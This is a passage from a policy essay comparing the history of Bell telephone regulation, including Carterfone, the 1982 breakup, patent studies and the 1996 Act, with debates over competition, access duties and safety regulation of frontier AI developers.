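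The Carterfone was a greater challenge because it connected Bell's network to another system. An operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle so the caller could talk to someone on a two-way radio. The FCC found that its maker had produced about 4,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned subscribers that using one was prohibited. In June the FCC ruled unanimously that the ban was, and always had been, "unreasonable, unlawful and unreasonably discriminatory" (FCC 1968). History of Computer Communications notes that telephone companies could still propose new rules to protect the network from harm.

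The number of firms making telephone equipment nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, according to *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI*, an essay by Lawrence, a policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division. Lawrence also credits the new policy with the invention of the answering machine, but answering machines already existed in 1949, when their manufacturers complained to the FCC that Bell would not let customers use them. Carterfone let makers of such devices reach subscribers, but Bell's local companies still decided whose switches and cables to buy.

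### The breakup

By 1974 Bell had a million employees and more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance service. That November the Justice Department sued again. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), the department charged that Bell had refused to connect rival long-distance companies to its local networks, refused to connect other makers' equipment, and steered its own purchases to Western Electric. The first charge closely resembled the independents' complaints before 1913, although the excluded companies now needed Bell's local lines to reach their customers.

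The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle, and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". He believed regulation gave Bell a reason to monopolise neighbouring markets. Regulators tightly controlled its local prices, so Bell could earn more by shutting competitors out of long-distance service and equipment, where regulation was looser.

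AT&T agreed to a settlement on 8 January 1982. Judge Harold Greene considered more than six hundred public comments on it, according to the opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, and the court entered the decree that August. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) formally amended the 1956 decree in the Western Electric case. The Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture* gives 1 January 1984 as the date AT&T spun off its 22 local companies as seven regional ones.

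AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and the 1982 decree freed it to enter computing. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. The government had tried in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the telephone companies, and the decree achieved this by splitting the telephone companies, rather than Western Electric, from AT&T.

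Greene wrote that "some other remedy is plainly required" because AT&T had kept competitors from reaching the local network on equal terms. According to the *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, the court found that Bell's control of local exchanges gave it both the ability and the incentive to shut out competitors. It could give them worse connections or use revenue from local customers to undercut their prices. To stop this, a regulator has to judge, case by case, whether a slow or faulty connection is deliberate and which business a shared cost belongs to. The FCC had taken seven years to rule on the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fit over a telephone mouthpiece. A local company separate from AT&T has much less reason to favour one long-distance carrier over another.

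The argument is strong, but it does not prove that regulation had to fail. Watzinger and Schnitzer call Bell's incentive to exclude competitors debatable, because the FCC could in principle have written rules to prevent it.

### What happened to innovation

Defenders of the monopoly could point to Bell Labs. Its scientists developed the transistor, the solar cell and information theory, and their work has earned nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. In 1950 it had 6,000 employees, a third of them scientists and engineers. A company with secure revenue could afford research that might not make money for decades. But secure revenue also allowed Bell to leave inventions unused. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if someone could record their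 conversations.

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the 1956 decree helped other inventors. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents then rose by a total of 17 percent over five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, older companies.

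None of this increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit concerned. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion. A new manufacturer could use Bell's technology for free, but Bell's local companies, its most important potential customers, bought from Western Electric. The clearest beneficiaries were in other industries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the suit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

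The breakup led the local companies to buy less of their equipment from Western Electric, whose share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer take these shares from the economists Olley and Pakes. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the effect on invention by comparing 232 of the patent office's narrow technology groups, in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, with 6,144 related groups in which it had received fewer. Patenting by American inventors followed similar trends in both until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990 it was 19 percent higher in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 31 percent. The increase is still 16 percent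 without software and data patents, so new laws on software patents do not explain it. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, so they were probably doing more than just filing more patents.

Bell's own patenting fell. Its successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a blend of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's record before 1982, a gap equal to 24 percent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. However, they produced about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth by citations. The estimate of Bell's decline is the less reliable of the two main results. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, and if IBM then patented more, the comparison overstates Bell's decline. If the breakup drew inventors away from the comparison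 fields, the 19 percent figure overstates the national gain. The data also stop in 1990, too early to show whether Bell Labs could sustain its long-term research under competition.

Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a broader objection. In *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, Jamison (2026) writes that nobody can know whether the 1956 decrees against AT&T and IBM slowed the development of artificial intelligence, because "history does not provide control groups". He is right about that question. There was only one Bell System, and no comparison of patents can show what it might have invented, or what those inventions would have been worth, if the decree had let it enter other businesses such as selling computers. The two patent studies use control groups to answer narrower questions, and they give good evidence that other inventors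 did more once they could use Bell's patents or sell to its former local companies.

### The 1996 Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened nearly every communications market to competition, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (1996) ended the 1982 decree as of the day the act became law. The act also made local companies share parts of their networks with new competitors. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC at the time, defends the sharing rules as necessary for competition, while Jamison and Thierer blame them for years of litigation. Mergers later undid much of the breakup, and Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes the old AT&T as having "in key respects, reassembled". Customers still have more choice than they had under Bell. Lawrence counts three large wireless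 carriers and, in many places, two or more wired networks.

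## The telephone precedent in arguments about frontier AI

No substantial argument about AI seems to rest on Kingsbury's letter. Writers who compare AI with the telephone usually cite later episodes, often drawing opposite lessons from the same episode. Jamison cites the 1956 consent decree as a warning against heavy regulation, while Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits the decree with allowing the internet to develop. Lawrence uses the Carterfone ruling and the breakup to argue for competition in AI. Reed Hundt and Tom Wheeler, both former FCC chairmen, conclude from the 1996 Act that AI needs an expert agency, but Jamison and Thierer conclude from the same Act that such an agency would do harm. CEI's *Misalignment by design* treats regulated monopoly as a model to avoid when building the networks AI needs.

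The anniversary essay from Brookings comes closest to describing a bargain. It calls the telephone network a natural monopoly and says duties of equal access and interconnection came "in exchange". This oversimplifies the history, since no single agreement gave Bell both its territory and its duties, and Bell was still refusing to connect rivals in the 1970s. Jamison, in the volume written with colleagues, blames state and local governments for the local monopolies and says they allowed competition only "in a few places". But Janson and Yoo's figures for 1902 show that competition was common in cities.

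A similar bargain for AI would let one or a few developers dominate in return for public duties and oversight. It makes sense only if a few firms will dominate anyway or should dominate. The government must also be able to define the duties, check that the firms perform them, and end the arrangement if it goes wrong.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration at several layers of the AI supply chain. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises the 2024 paper's two arguments for natural monopoly. The first is that training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, so the cost per answer falls as a company grows. The second is that more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Narechania and Sitaraman's possible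 remedies include regulating prices and quality as for a utility, financing competitors and building a public alternative.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running the company's models for users at around $5 billion. The table uses those rough figures to compare one company serving everyone with two companies that each train a model and serve half the users. The last row shows how the result changes if training costs ten times as much.

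| Training cost per model | Total cost, one company | Total cost, two companies | Extra cost of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17 percent |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 67 percent |

A single company is cheaper in both rows, so AI meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly under these assumptions. Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that the extra cost in the first row is a modest price for competition. However, their figures leave out research, which they say absorbs all the leading companies' profits and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. Rival companies duplicate some of that research too, so competition probably raises costs by more than 17 percent. Some of the duplication is useful, though, because companies that disagree about how to improve AI can test different ideas.

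Goldstein and Salib also argue that other companies catch up quickly. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a stronger model for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, but they also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. If both trends held, a competitor could match a $1 billion model for $250 million after 16 months, but by then the newest model would cost $4 billion.

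Goldstein and Salib think this gap may be useful. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a new product. About four leading developers, with cheaper competitors some months behind, might be close to ideal. This argument supports temporary profits but not a protected monopoly, which would shut out the competitors that keep profits temporary. In *Captured Innovation*, Showalter and Edelson (2025) add that technology monopolists invent things but hold back or weaken inventions that threaten their existing business, as Bell did with its answering machine.

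Network effects are also weaker in AI. A Portland household in 1913 needed a Bell telephone to call its neighbours with Bell telephones, but someone using a chatbot loses little if the neighbours use another one. Lawrence thinks popular models may still improve faster by learning from their users. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now make most of their progress by training models on problems with checkable answers, which takes little user data. That is convincing for mathematics and programming, but they concede that it may not hold for work such as an electrician's, which a model might have to learn by watching people. Customers can also get stuck with a supplier for reasons other than network effects. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large models complain of high switching costs.

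Lawrence's evidence from telephone surveillance suggests that supervision does not require a monopoly, although some people might still favour a few dominant AI developers because they would be easier to supervise. The three main American mobile operators together receive thousands of law enforcement requests a day. They answer them through dedicated staff and standard reporting systems, under statutes that specify what officials may ask for and when a judge must be involved. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone request usually concerns a known person and an existing record, whereas an AI regulator also needs to discover what a new model can do. Another difficulty, which Lawrence acknowledges, is that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can modify the model to remove its restrictions.

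Competitors weaken this safety argument as well as the economic case for a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib say freely available models match the frontier within about six months. If so, duties that bind only a few favoured developers would delay a dangerous capability by about that long. A longer delay would require rules for other developers too, which a bargain with the leaders could not impose.

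### Specifying the duties

Telephone regulators could define many duties in terms of a call. To get new mobile companies to compete with Bell's successors, Hundt's FCC set the price of passing a call to a landline customer at about a tenth of a cent a minute. Hundt says this stopped the landline companies from exploiting their hold on nearly every home and business.

The same agency had much more trouble with the rules that made local companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. Leasing required a separate price for each part of the network, while passing on a call was a single service with one price. Thierer counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in the three main orders. Jamison adds that firms relying on leased networks often grew quickly and then disappeared.

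Wheeler's AI proposal, in the Brookings article on the 1996 Act, includes duties of both kinds. Companies that control essential inputs would have to offer computing power, models and distribution on fair and non-discriminatory terms, subject to limits for safety and national security. A rule against charging competitors more for the same model resembles a rule on the price for passing on a call. Providing fair access to scarce computing power is more like leasing out a network, because somebody has to decide who gets how much.

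Setting the price would be even harder. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) in January 2025, and by August a better model cost $1.25. A regulator that took a year to set a price would have set it for an obsolete product. Bell's pricing formula would also have rewarded developers for building more data centres than they needed. Goldstein and Salib's main objection is that a utility regulator would have to decide what counts as a good model, when even leading researchers disagree about how to make one.

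Jamison also expects AI rules based on types of model, uses or industries to become outdated, as the categories in telephone law did. Telephone law separated local calls from long-distance calls and communications from computing, and these distinctions outlasted the technology behind them. After the breakup, Bell's former local companies filed thousands of requests for exemptions from limits on their business, and the Justice Department and the court had to review each one. The objection is especially strong against a protected monopoly, which cannot exist without a legal boundary around its market. Wheeler tries to avoid the problem by regulating how dominant companies behave rather than what their technology does, though the agency would still have to decide which companies are dominant and which inputs are essential.

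Hundt's proposed Artificial Intelligence Commission would have a much wider remit. The nine reasons Hundt gives for it include engineered viruses, unemployment, electricity for data centres and competition with China. A single set of duties could not cover all of this, but Hundt does not propose giving developers a monopoly in return for accepting duties. In the 1990s Hundt's FCC limited how much of the radio spectrum one company could buy, to keep several competitors in each market. The commission would therefore be an alternative to the telephone bargain.

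### Promises, inspections and state laws

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House, with no regulator to check compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 may have had good security and not disclosed it, but unless companies have to report, the public cannot tell which ones kept their promises.

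Inspection would help only if the inspectors were independent. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that most AI safety work has been voluntary and led by industry, and that companies including Anthropic helped the American and British safety institutes set standards. According to R Street Institute, Thierer believes that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading AI companies, which then help write their own rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to protect its position. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because a useful rule can also suit the company. It matters more whether the rule makes entry harder for smaller competitors.

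New York's law mostly avoids that problem. From January 2027, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California already requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

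None of these states offers developers a protected market or controls their prices. Goldstein and Salib support safety regulation but oppose regulated monopoly, which is a separate policy. A government that can impose duties by law has little reason to grant a monopoly in exchange for them. In 1913 the Justice Department was in a weaker position, because courts had been reluctant to use antitrust law to open Bell's long-distance lines.

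The state laws may still prove weak. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.01% of the $13 billion in revenue that Goldstein and Salib cite for OpenAI in 2025. A published framework can also be vague, which makes the Illinois audits important.

Wheeler argues that an agency must secure open access before it can oversee AI, because nobody can audit systems they cannot "see, test, or access". This confuses access for competitors with access for inspectors. An auditor can examine a model that its developer refuses to sell, and buying access to a model doesn't show a competitor how the developer protects the weights.

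Thierer doubts that an expert agency would use its powers well. In 1983 Congress told the FCC to make opponents of a new technology prove that the technology was against the public interest, and Thierer says the agency mostly ignored the instruction. The FCC also used its power over mergers to obtain "voluntary concessions" that it could not have required through normal procedures. George Perkins had objected to similar private dealing in 1913. Hundt replies that the FCC had to publish its proposals, consider comments, explain its decisions and defend them in court. Those safeguards work for general rules, but they do little to protect a company that accepts conditions because it needs a merger approved. An AI agency would be tempted to seek similar concessions if a developer needed the agency's continued goodwill to stay dominant.

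### Ending a bargain

Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook's complaint that regulation often fails to "disappear" when the natural monopoly does. Thierer notes that the FCC did not repeal its Morse code rules until 2007 or its telegraph rules until 2025. The Bell monopoly itself lasted long after its critics had identified the problem. The breakup came 35 years after the Justice Department sued over Western Electric.

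A monopoly justified by training costs could become outdated much sooner. If the cost of matching a $1 billion model halved every eight months, it would fall to about $5.5 million after five years. The leading developer might still be far ahead with newer models, but the original reason for protecting it would be gone.

The arrangement could still last because the government and the public had come to depend on it. A government that relied on one developer's models for defence would have reason to protect that developer, as the Defense Department protected Bell in the 1950s. If the developer also had to fund cheap public access from its profits, users would have reason to defend the monopoly, as happened with subsidised telephone service. With an expiry date in the law, the monopoly's supporters would have to argue for renewal, which Congress could still grant.

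### The 1913 promises applied to AI

Wheeler compares telephone interconnection with access to the inputs that AI applications need. A dispute over the startup Windsurf shows why access matters. Windsurf had adapted an Anthropic model as the default for its coding assistant. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI Neutrality* (2026), Anthropic cut off access when reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Bell likewise refused to connect its competitors.

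The comparison fails in one important respect, because an independent telephone company had no other way to reach Bell's customers, while a startup can replace one model with another, at some cost, as long as several good ones are for sale. The access proposals address a weakness in Kingsbury's letter, which promised connections but let Bell add a surcharge and refuse short calls. Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) proposes forbidding unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality, so a developer could not comply by selling competitors a slower service.

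Nobody seems to have applied Kingsbury's other two promises to AI, but both have rough parallels. The ban on buying competing telephone companies suggests a ban on leading AI developers buying their rivals. AI companies could avoid such a ban more easily, because Bell needed a competitor's exchange and wires to take over its customers, while an AI company can gain much of a rival's value by hiring its researchers. Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants* reports that Microsoft hired most of the team at Inflection AI, another developer. A promise modelled on the 1913 one would not have prevented this, because it covered only control of companies.

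Bell's sale of its Western Union shares is a possible precedent for making cloud companies sell their stakes in AI developers. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* argues that technology giants are using such relationships to co-opt promising startups. Goldstein and Salib reply that no investor has outright control of OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Microsoft and OpenAI are often in conflict. But a minority stake can bring a great deal of influence, as Bell's did at Western Union.

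The larger difference is that Western Union was in a neighbouring business, whereas cloud companies supply the computing power that developers need. Selling the shares would not end that dependence. As suppliers, the cloud companies are more like Western Electric. Kingsbury's letter did not mention that company, and Western Electric's hold on Bell's purchases loosened only after the breakup.
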